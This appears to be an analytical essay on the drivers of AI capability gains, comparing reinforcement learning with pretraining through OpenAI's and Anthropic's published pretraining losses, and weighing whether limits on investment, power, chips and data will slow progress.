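Such experiments cannot show whether a solution was new to the model, because nobody knows everything in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. The model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to finish by applying one rule at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, so if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a". It learned such shortcuts reliably only if its pretraining data had contained runs of several reductions in a row.

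The main result held for Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining provides the ingredients and reinforcement learning builds the procedures.

Reinforcement learning could give a model abilities it lacked for all practical purposes, even if it only makes the model more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the task about once in a thousand attempts, too rarely to learn much from it. If practice on easier tasks raises its success at each step to 90%, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. Training on this task can then prepare it for harder ones.

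By late 2026, researchers had found clear cases on both sides. Cheng and colleagues most often saw the pattern Yue and colleagues had described, with pass@1 rising and pass@1024 falling, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes these declines to training for too long. It also reports that some problems the original model had never solved became solvable even as the overall figure fell.

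Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original model, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that was absent from the original model's 16 attempts. This is weak evidence that training created new strategies, since a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. They also proved, for a simplified model, that shifting the balance among existing strategies can either raise or lower pass@k, so a change in pass@k doesn't show whether a model has learned a new strategy.

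No one in this dispute has shown that reinforcement learning can work without a good pretrained model. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, pretraining loss predicted how well a model would play after reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. But the best way to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning changed as the total grew. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

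## What the companies' pretraining records show about each driver

Companies measure pretraining loss before any reinforcement learning, so loss records can help separate the drivers of improvement. If test scores rise while the loss stays level, the improvement probably came from later training or longer reasoning. If the loss falls, the pretrained model has improved, through more compute or better data and methods.

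The leading companies kept these records secret until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Pachocki hoped that other companies would do the same and agree on safety limits based partly on loss. Anthropic published its record on 4 December, although Kaplan sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

### OpenAI's record before 2026

The table lists losses reported by overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心, alongside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

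| OpenAI model | Release | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

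GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting OpenAI's code, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released o3, it similarly reported that large-scale reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining.

GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length. Its better pretraining still helped, since it beat GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning, by 10 points. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to put a floor under a model's capability but no ceiling on it.

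Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

The 2024 speed-up in capability, which Epoch AI dates to April, give or take several months, happened in the middle of this period. It seems to have come mainly from OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), split the record of the best models by company and found that OpenAI's scores began to climb about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. OpenAI's progress therefore sped up while its loss was barely moving. This is probably the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the speed-up.

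Pretraining may still have improved. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, its vice president of research for training, Aidan Clark, told Fortune (2025) that the company had made improvements across the board, including in pretraining. A developer with a better pretraining method can get a lower loss for the same money, or the same loss for less. The second choice does not show up in a record of losses, but it matters a good deal for a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens before it answers. If a pretrained model costs half as much to run, the company can let it reason for twice as long at the same cost, or give it twice as many practice attempts. Better data and algorithms may have contributed indirectly to the scores of 2024 and 2025 in this way.

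The flat record of pretraining loss is evidence against computing power as a driver only in pretraining. During the same months, OpenAI was multiplying the compute it used for reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss does not reflect that compute or test-time compute. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI states that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

### The steep fall in 2026

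Two days after OpenAI's release, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to its losses, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. Mowshowitz dates the start of the improvement to GPT-5.3.

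Scaling laws imply the opposite, that each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last even if a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year.

Capability improved more slowly in the period when loss fell more. o3 came out 11 months after GPT-4o and scored 22 points higher, a pace of 24 points a year, with the loss almost unchanged. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 19 months after o3 and scored 27 points higher, a pace of 17 points a year, although the loss had fallen by 0.141. The earlier pace is a high standard for comparison because it includes the one-off benefit of teaching models to reason. Even so, the same fall in loss clearly does not always produce the same gain in points. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a fall in loss of only 0.028. With the same gain per unit of loss, GPT-6.2 Astra should have scored about 50 points higher than o3.

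Pachocki bases his case for loss more on particular achievements than on index scores. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The mathematical results are real, but 0.76 may not be a strict threshold. The models that reached it also had far more reinforcement learning than those of 2024, and nobody has shown what a model with the same post-training and a loss of 0.90 could do.

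### Faster research or stored-up gains

OpenAI's loss could have started to fall faster because the company enlarged its training runs faster, or because it found better methods and data faster, perhaps with the help of its own AI tools. Either would be a reason to expect the steep trend to last.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposes a duller explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. On this account OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. Its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept buying chips, but neither reached a released model until OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026. Then two years of gains arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, in much these terms, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By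 gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one bigger run after the repair. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, only that it is "the null hypothesis to beat".

A rough calculation suggests that catching up on missed growth in pretraining compute could account for most or all of the fall in loss on OpenAI's code from 0.904 to 0.761, without any new discovery. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 30 months after GPT-4o. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown fivefold a year in that time, like that of the industry's leaders, it would have grown about 56-fold (5^2.5). Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, ten times more compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. The compute needed for the fall therefore depends on how much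 of the loss is irreducible, which no outsider knows. If the irreducible part is 0.5, the fall takes about 17 times more compute, and if it is 0.6, about 60 times more.

GPT-4.5 complicates this calculation. *GPT 4.5*, notes on an interview with the team that trained it, records a convention at OpenAI that each whole version number stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stood for a tenfold one. If the convention refers to compute, a tenfold increase lowered the loss by only 0.034, from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.876. At that rate, the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken more than four further tenfold increases, which is impossible. Either GPT-4.5 shows how much extra compute normally lowers the loss, in which case better data and methods must have caused most of the fall in 2026, or it suffered the failure that gw describes and improved much less than it should have for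 its compute.

Other companies' progress in 2025 fits gw's account. According to Fortune, Google's researchers credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. This surprised people who thought pretraining could yield little further improvement, and some speculated that it had caught OpenAI off guard. When one company has a problem with pretraining that its rival doesn't, the cause is more likely to be that company's engineering than pretraining itself.

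gw's account implies that the loss will soon fall more slowly, because stored-up gains run out. A lasting increase in the pace of research implies no such slowdown. OpenAI's unreleased model shows no sign of one so far. Its loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about ten weeks of progress at the new rate. But one model, possibly from the same series of enlarged runs, is weak evidence about 2027.

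### Anthropic's record

*Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese report on the release, explains that each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic's much lower losses therefore do not mean that its models predict better than OpenAI's, and only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The losses and scores below come from 机器之心, which dates Fable 5.2 to September, although Anthropic released it on 9 November.

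| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
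| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's models also improved with little or no change in pretraining loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss, and Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 by almost five points with a loss difference of 0.002. Fable 5.2 came three months after the unreleased August model and scores 3.6 points higher with nearly the same loss. OpenAI and Anthropic have different staff, data and methods, yet both raised capability a long way without improving pretraining loss, so the gap between GPT-4o and o3 was not peculiar to OpenAI. Comparisons between the companies slightly favor Claude because Anthropic tested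 its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

The evidence for the sevenfold break is weaker. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. The sharp drop in 2026 that 机器之心 describes is mainly in models Anthropic has not released. If the best of those is included, the loss has fallen at a rate of 0.043 a year since April, about twice the earlier pace. That figure overstates the recent pace because it compares the release date of one model with the internal date of another.

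Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of the two companies' released models fell by similar amounts, 16% at OpenAI and 15% at Anthropic. If the best unreleased models are included, the fall is 19% at both. OpenAI's improvement came almost entirely in the last year, while Anthropic's was spread more evenly, as one would expect if OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. The similar totals could be a coincidence, since some of the loss on any text is irreducible and that share may differ between the two codebases, but on balance Anthropic's record makes gw's explanation more plausible.

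Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a fifth or less of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth in capability. As a result, he says, a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. But he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that the developer with the largest training run leads, though the one with the most chips still might.

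Anthropic's pretraining losses do not explain why its capability scores have risen faster since late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*. The loss of the released models also fell at nearly the same pace as before, so post-training is an obvious candidate. nostalgebraist asks why people should not conclude that the speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. Each company has had one speed-up of about twofold, and nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were not good enough to help much.

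The answer depends partly on whether Anthropic's scores jumped once or began to climb more steeply. dprkay redrew METR's graph of the scores in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. dprkay also guesses that an advance in pretraining takes three to six months longer to show up in a model than one in post-training. If so, some of what changed in Anthropic's pretraining research in early 2026 would appear only in the newest models, which show the steepest fall in loss.

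The second company's record suggests that the break in OpenAI's record was largely particular to OpenAI. Neither company has published the compute behind each point, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of compute from that of methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's plot redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the models lay on one smooth curve, compute would explain their lower loss. Better data or algorithms would explain the lower loss of any model that fell below its predecessors' curve.

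### Open-weight models with the same loss

Outsiders can measure the loss of open-weight models themselves. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), did so for 19 reasoning models whose pretrained versions are also public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted a formula of this form:

ECI = constant + b × (pretraining loss) + c × (release date in years)

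The number c, the yearly improvement among models with equal loss, is estimated at 6.9 points (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that improvement (range 35% to 75%) remains when loss is held fixed. The formula fits the scores closely (R² = 0.90).

If two models have the same loss and one is a year newer, the formula predicts that the newer one will score about seven points higher. To keep up with the best open-weight models, it would need about six more points from a lower loss. For these models, then, the evidence does not favor either pretraining or post-training as the main driver.

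The split is not clean, because the date stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from the loss, and some of that may belong to pretraining. For example, a developer could add worked solutions to the pretraining text, which would make the model easier to train in reasoning later without much lowering its loss on ordinary web pages. Open-weight developers can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of the 6.9 points may come from those models. Random error in the measured losses would also raise the estimate, because newer models tend to have lower losses and the regression would attribute some of the effect of lower loss to the date.

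On the other hand, the sample contains only reasoning models, so it misses the gain from first teaching models to reason. Comparing GPT-4o with o1 suggests that this step added 15 points or more at OpenAI. Over a period that includes this step, post-training probably explains more than half of the progress. Ivanov doubts that the 52% would hold for the leading closed models, particularly if companies stopped lowering pretraining loss and put all their effort into the remaining methods.

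### Problems with loss as a measure

Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct its loss figures for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used o200k, which has about twice as many entries. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on the old scale, and its improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.05 instead of 0.006. Progress before 2026 would then look less flat, and METR's ratio would fall from seven to roughly four. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 would still hold if both use the same tokenizer.

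OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small. This matters less when comparing models, because they all predict the same tokens, so a difficult passage raises all their losses together and leaves the differences fairly steady. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have chosen the test to make its 2026 results look impressive. *GPT 4.5* quotes the team in 2025 already calling the internal codebase its best held-out test and joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

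The use of code is a more serious problem. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, and notes that recent models train with more focus on code. A model that has seen more code will predict code better, even if it is no better at anything else. Patel and Han (2026) therefore compared their models by benchmarks instead of loss in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

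Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact but accepts that it could be. Ivanov's data are some evidence that it is not. He measured each model on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for the tokenizers. Losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. But his 19 models include none of OpenAI's closed ones, and OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more abruptly than open-weight developers did. Anthropic's record also uses code, so it cannot settle the question. OpenAI could largely settle it by publishing the same models' losses on ordinary prose.

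Loss can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. 机器之心 lists more realistic examples from Kaplan's post, such as changing how quickly the learning rate shrinks at the end of training, adding a second training goal alongside prediction, or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these can raise the loss without harming the model that customers eventually use. Kaplan worries that companies would exploit this if a limit gave them a reason to look worse. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such reason when they collected the figures they have now published, but a change in training procedure could still have shifted a few of the points by accident.

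## The case that progress will slow as money, power, chips and data run short

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses were still falling in November 2026, and people who expect a slowdown need not dispute it. Their argument is about how fast the inputs must grow to keep progress going:

1. AI has improved quickly because companies have multiplied their inputs, above all computing power, several-fold a year.
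2. No input can grow that fast for long, because it soon takes up a large share of something limited, such as investors' money, the world's chip production or everything people have written.
3. Progress will therefore slow, unless gains in efficiency make up the difference.

The first premise is less secure than it was two years ago. Data on the training compute of closed models have been scarce since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than the largest runs of 2025. But a company uses compute for much more than its largest training run. Anthropic was reportedly set to raise its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $6 billion in the second.

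### What better chips alone would deliver

Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, while chip performance per dollar grows only 1.49-fold. The remaining factor of about 3.4 a year must come from larger budgets, longer training runs and other changes. If better chips were the only source of growth, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years instead of about 17 months. That estimate assumes steady improvement, but Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

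Longer training runs will probably soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. Their length has grown 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the longest to reach that limit around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029). A long run keeps using the methods that existed when it started. The faster methods improve, the more a company loses by waiting for the run to finish, which is why Redwood Research expected runs to get shorter. If runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

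*Slowdown After 2028* bases a similar forecast on the size of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, which would make it about 150 times as powerful. That is growth of 3.5-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so scaling that took six years would take 20 to 25. Annual growth would then fall from 3.5-fold to about 1.4-fold, roughly what better chips provide without larger budgets.

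### Money

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from large cloud companies, so their growth depends on those companies' capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year.

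Until recently, these companies could pay for it all from the cash their businesses generated. But Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow only 23%, so capital expenditure would catch up with cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. On these trends, Alphabet, Google's parent company, would start spending more cash than it generated in early 2027, and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Both did so earlier, in the third quarter of 2026. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports a shortfall of $9.1 billion at Alphabet, though a European fine and a large inventory bill contributed. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports a shortfall of $42.4 billion over a year at Amazon.

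Outside investors now cover the gap. FactSet (2026) calculates that new debt equalled 9% of the five companies' capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. In June Alphabet arranged to raise $84.75 billion by issuing shares. The five have also signed roughly $820 billion of lease commitments that do not yet appear as debt on their balance sheets. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) concludes that the boom now depends on investors' continued willingness to fund it.

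Forecasts of how long investors will keep paying depend on judgment, and they differ. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) also assumes that spending will grow more slowly from 2028, and expects the companies' cash flow to recover only in 2029.

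Flat spending would slow the growth of compute considerably. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, about what one would expect when spending grows 1.7-fold and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. With flat spending, it would grow only 1.49-fold a year. Growth in the total computing power of the world's AI chips would slow more gradually, because each year's purchases add to the existing stock. If purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year when spending levelled off, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the next year, 1.7-fold in the year after and 1.6-fold in the third, assuming no chips wore out.

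However, the consensus has a poor record. FactSet notes that analysts have repeatedly raised their estimates and pushed back the expected peak in spending growth. S&P Global Market Intelligence raised its forecast of the five companies' total for 2026–2030 from $5.3 trillion in August to $5.8 trillion in December, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese financial report. The research firm TrendForce expects spending by a larger group of nine companies, four of them Chinese, to grow 60% in 2027 to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

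The size of the economy sets a firmer limit. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and compares this with earlier investment booms, which peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. If AI investment instead grew 70% a year and GDP grew 5%, it would reach about 4.7% of GDP in 2028 and pass 5% in 2029. For investment to keep growing like that, AI would probably need to have made the whole economy grow much faster.

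OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while. Epoch AI estimates that together they used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to multiply its capital expenditure by about 2.7 every year (4/1.49).

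Spending could also fall suddenly, because so much of it depends on two customers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have signed contracts for $2.5 trillion of future revenue, and 金融界 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which lose money, account for 40% of it. Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. But revenue has grown fast so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

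### Power and building time

A gigawatt is enough power for roughly a million American homes, and a data center of that size takes about 2.1 years to build. OpenAI's data centers had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029, close to a third of average US electricity use. OpenAI expects slower growth and forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12, for example, would mean growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

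Power shortages already hold companies back. Microsoft had $80 billion of orders for its Azure cloud service that it could not fill for lack of power, according to Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026*. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because capacity from other suppliers had arrived late, although its chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. Companies can make up these delays once a site has its building and its grid connection or generators. A lasting slowdown would require new sites to keep falling further behind demand.

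The computing power of the largest AI data center is growing more slowly than training compute has. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the computing power of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. To enlarge training runs faster than that, a company would have to use a larger share of a data center, train for longer or spread one run over several data centers.

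### Chips and memory

A finished AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package, so a shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity can hold up production. Memory was the clearest shortage in 2026. FactSet reports that demand exceeded supply and that the shortage also raised the prices of other kinds of memory. When suppliers cannot expand quickly, some extra spending goes to higher prices instead of more compute. The five companies' spending on processors and servers roughly doubled to $380 billion, but higher prices absorbed part of the increase. The hourly price of renting a chip also rose by about 30%.

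Redwood Research expected either investment or chip factories to slow the growth of compute by around 2029. It guessed in May 2025 that AI chips took up about 15% of the capacity of the relevant factories, which left room for fewer than three doublings. If AI's use of factories grew in line with spending, at 1.7-fold a year, it would reach 100% around the end of 2028. The date is approximate because some of the spending goes on higher prices, other industries will not give up all their chips, and manufacturers can build more factories, though growth would then depend on how fast they could build them.

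Chips also wear out or become obsolete. Companies usually assume they will last five or six years. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60% of capital expenditure in 2026, up from 43% in 2022. If budgets stayed flat, a growing share would therefore go to replacing old chips, and the stock of chips would grow more slowly than in the calculation above.

### Human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that training sets would grow as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. This would happen slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, as they now routinely do.

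A much larger stock of text would delay the shortage by only a few years. Under the Chinchilla rule, the text needed for training grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the text needed grows about 2.2-fold. A company that now trains on 30 trillion tokens would exhaust a usable stock of 100 trillion in a year and a half, and a stock ten times larger in a little over four years. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that pretraining will use up the natural text this decade, leaving no new supply for the slower scaling that follows.

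Repeating text also delays the shortage only briefly. If a model could learn as much from reading all its text four times as from reading four times as much new text, the company would gain about 1.7 years. Repetition must also eventually stop helping.

Villalobos and colleagues suggested synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient learning as ways to keep making progress. Synthetic data makes up for a shortage of text by using more compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a model that trains on text from a model of its own size uses a third more compute than one that trains on existing text. If a checker rejects three of every four tokens, generation takes eight operations per parameter for each token kept, and the total is 2.3 times as much as for existing text. This is practical where a program can recognize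 good answers, as in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether synthetic data can replace human writing on subjects where nobody can easily check the result.

The evidence of a shortage is weakest for text. Redwood Research noted reports that companies had run out of good text by 2025, but thought the same facts could also mean that adding more text of the same quality brought little improvement. OpenAI's loss fell steeply the following year, which shows that any shortage was not yet decisive.

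### Reinforcement learning as a one-time boost

Even if all these inputs kept growing, progress might slow because part of the recent gain came from scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which can happen only once. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. From there, a company could increase its reinforcement learning compute almost 27-fold before it matched pretraining, while only about doubling its total training compute. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and at that pace reinforcement learning would match pretraining in less than two generations of models. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

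In May 2025, Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had already used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. It thought OpenAI had enough chips for roughly 30 times more, and expected the company to reach that limit fairly soon. It also thought labor might run short, because if people have to build most training environments by hand, the number of environments cannot grow tenfold with every model.

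Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, adds that each further increase buys little. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that a company needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more test-time compute. A web version, *How well does RL scale?*, extends the comparison to pretraining:

- Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
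- Earlier research suggests that about 1,000 times more test-time compute gives the same gain as 100 times more training.
- Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as test-time compute, so the same step would take about 1,000,000 times more of it.

A plausible cause of the inefficiency is that a right-or-wrong check on an answer of thousands of tokens gives at most one bit of information, whereas pretraining corrects a model at every token. Ord concludes that most future gains from this kind of training will require models to reason for much longer, which makes each use more expensive.

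The estimate of a million is very rough, since it chains together several other estimates, and the results behind it come from OpenAI's first reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues found that larger pretrained models gain more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. If a company improves its pretrained model and its training methods at the same time, its progress need not follow Ord's curve.

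Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate through November 2026, so the end of the boost has not shown up there yet. The catching up may have taken longer than Redwood Research expected. Or OpenAI's pretraining may have begun to improve just as the boost ran out, which would hide the slowdown in the index.

### How far a compute slowdown would delay AI

The length of any delay depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Growth in "effective compute" is the growth in compute multiplied by the growth in efficiency, and capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. The table shows what would happen if budgets stopped growing and compute grew only 1.49-fold a year.

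| Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute now | After the slowdown | Pace compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still improves tenfold a year | 50x a year | 15x a year | 69% |
| Still improves threefold a year | 15x a year | 4.5x a year | 55% |
| Now threefold, slows in step with compute | 15x a year | 2x a year | 25% |

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the assumption in the last row. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute. In their model, ideas also get harder to find, so efficiency can keep improving at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps multiplying. The time horizon then grows in proportion to compute:

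future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth here means the rate of exponential growth. If that rate halves for compute, it halves for the time horizon too.

They applied the formula to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute grows near its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a month by 2033, instead of 2029. They would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder goal because more of the progress it requires comes after the slowdown. If the pace fell to a quarter, for example, a goal that was one year away would be delayed by three years, and a goal that was two years away by six.

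Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although it levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They regard this as limited evidence because it comes from only two model families.

The baseline already looks too slow. The longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours in April 2026, about 3.3 doublings short of a working month (167 hours). At METR's old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2028, and at one every four months, in mid-2027. METR's measurements are unreliable at this length, but the speed-up that began in 2024 is also a problem for the forecasting model. The horizon grew about twice as fast as before without a comparable acceleration in total compute, so horizon growth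 is not always proportional to compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues also assume in their model that compute, not researchers' labor, limits the discovery of better methods. They acknowledge that this leaves out the possibility that AI systems could speed up research enough to make up for the missing compute.

### Earlier predictions of a wall

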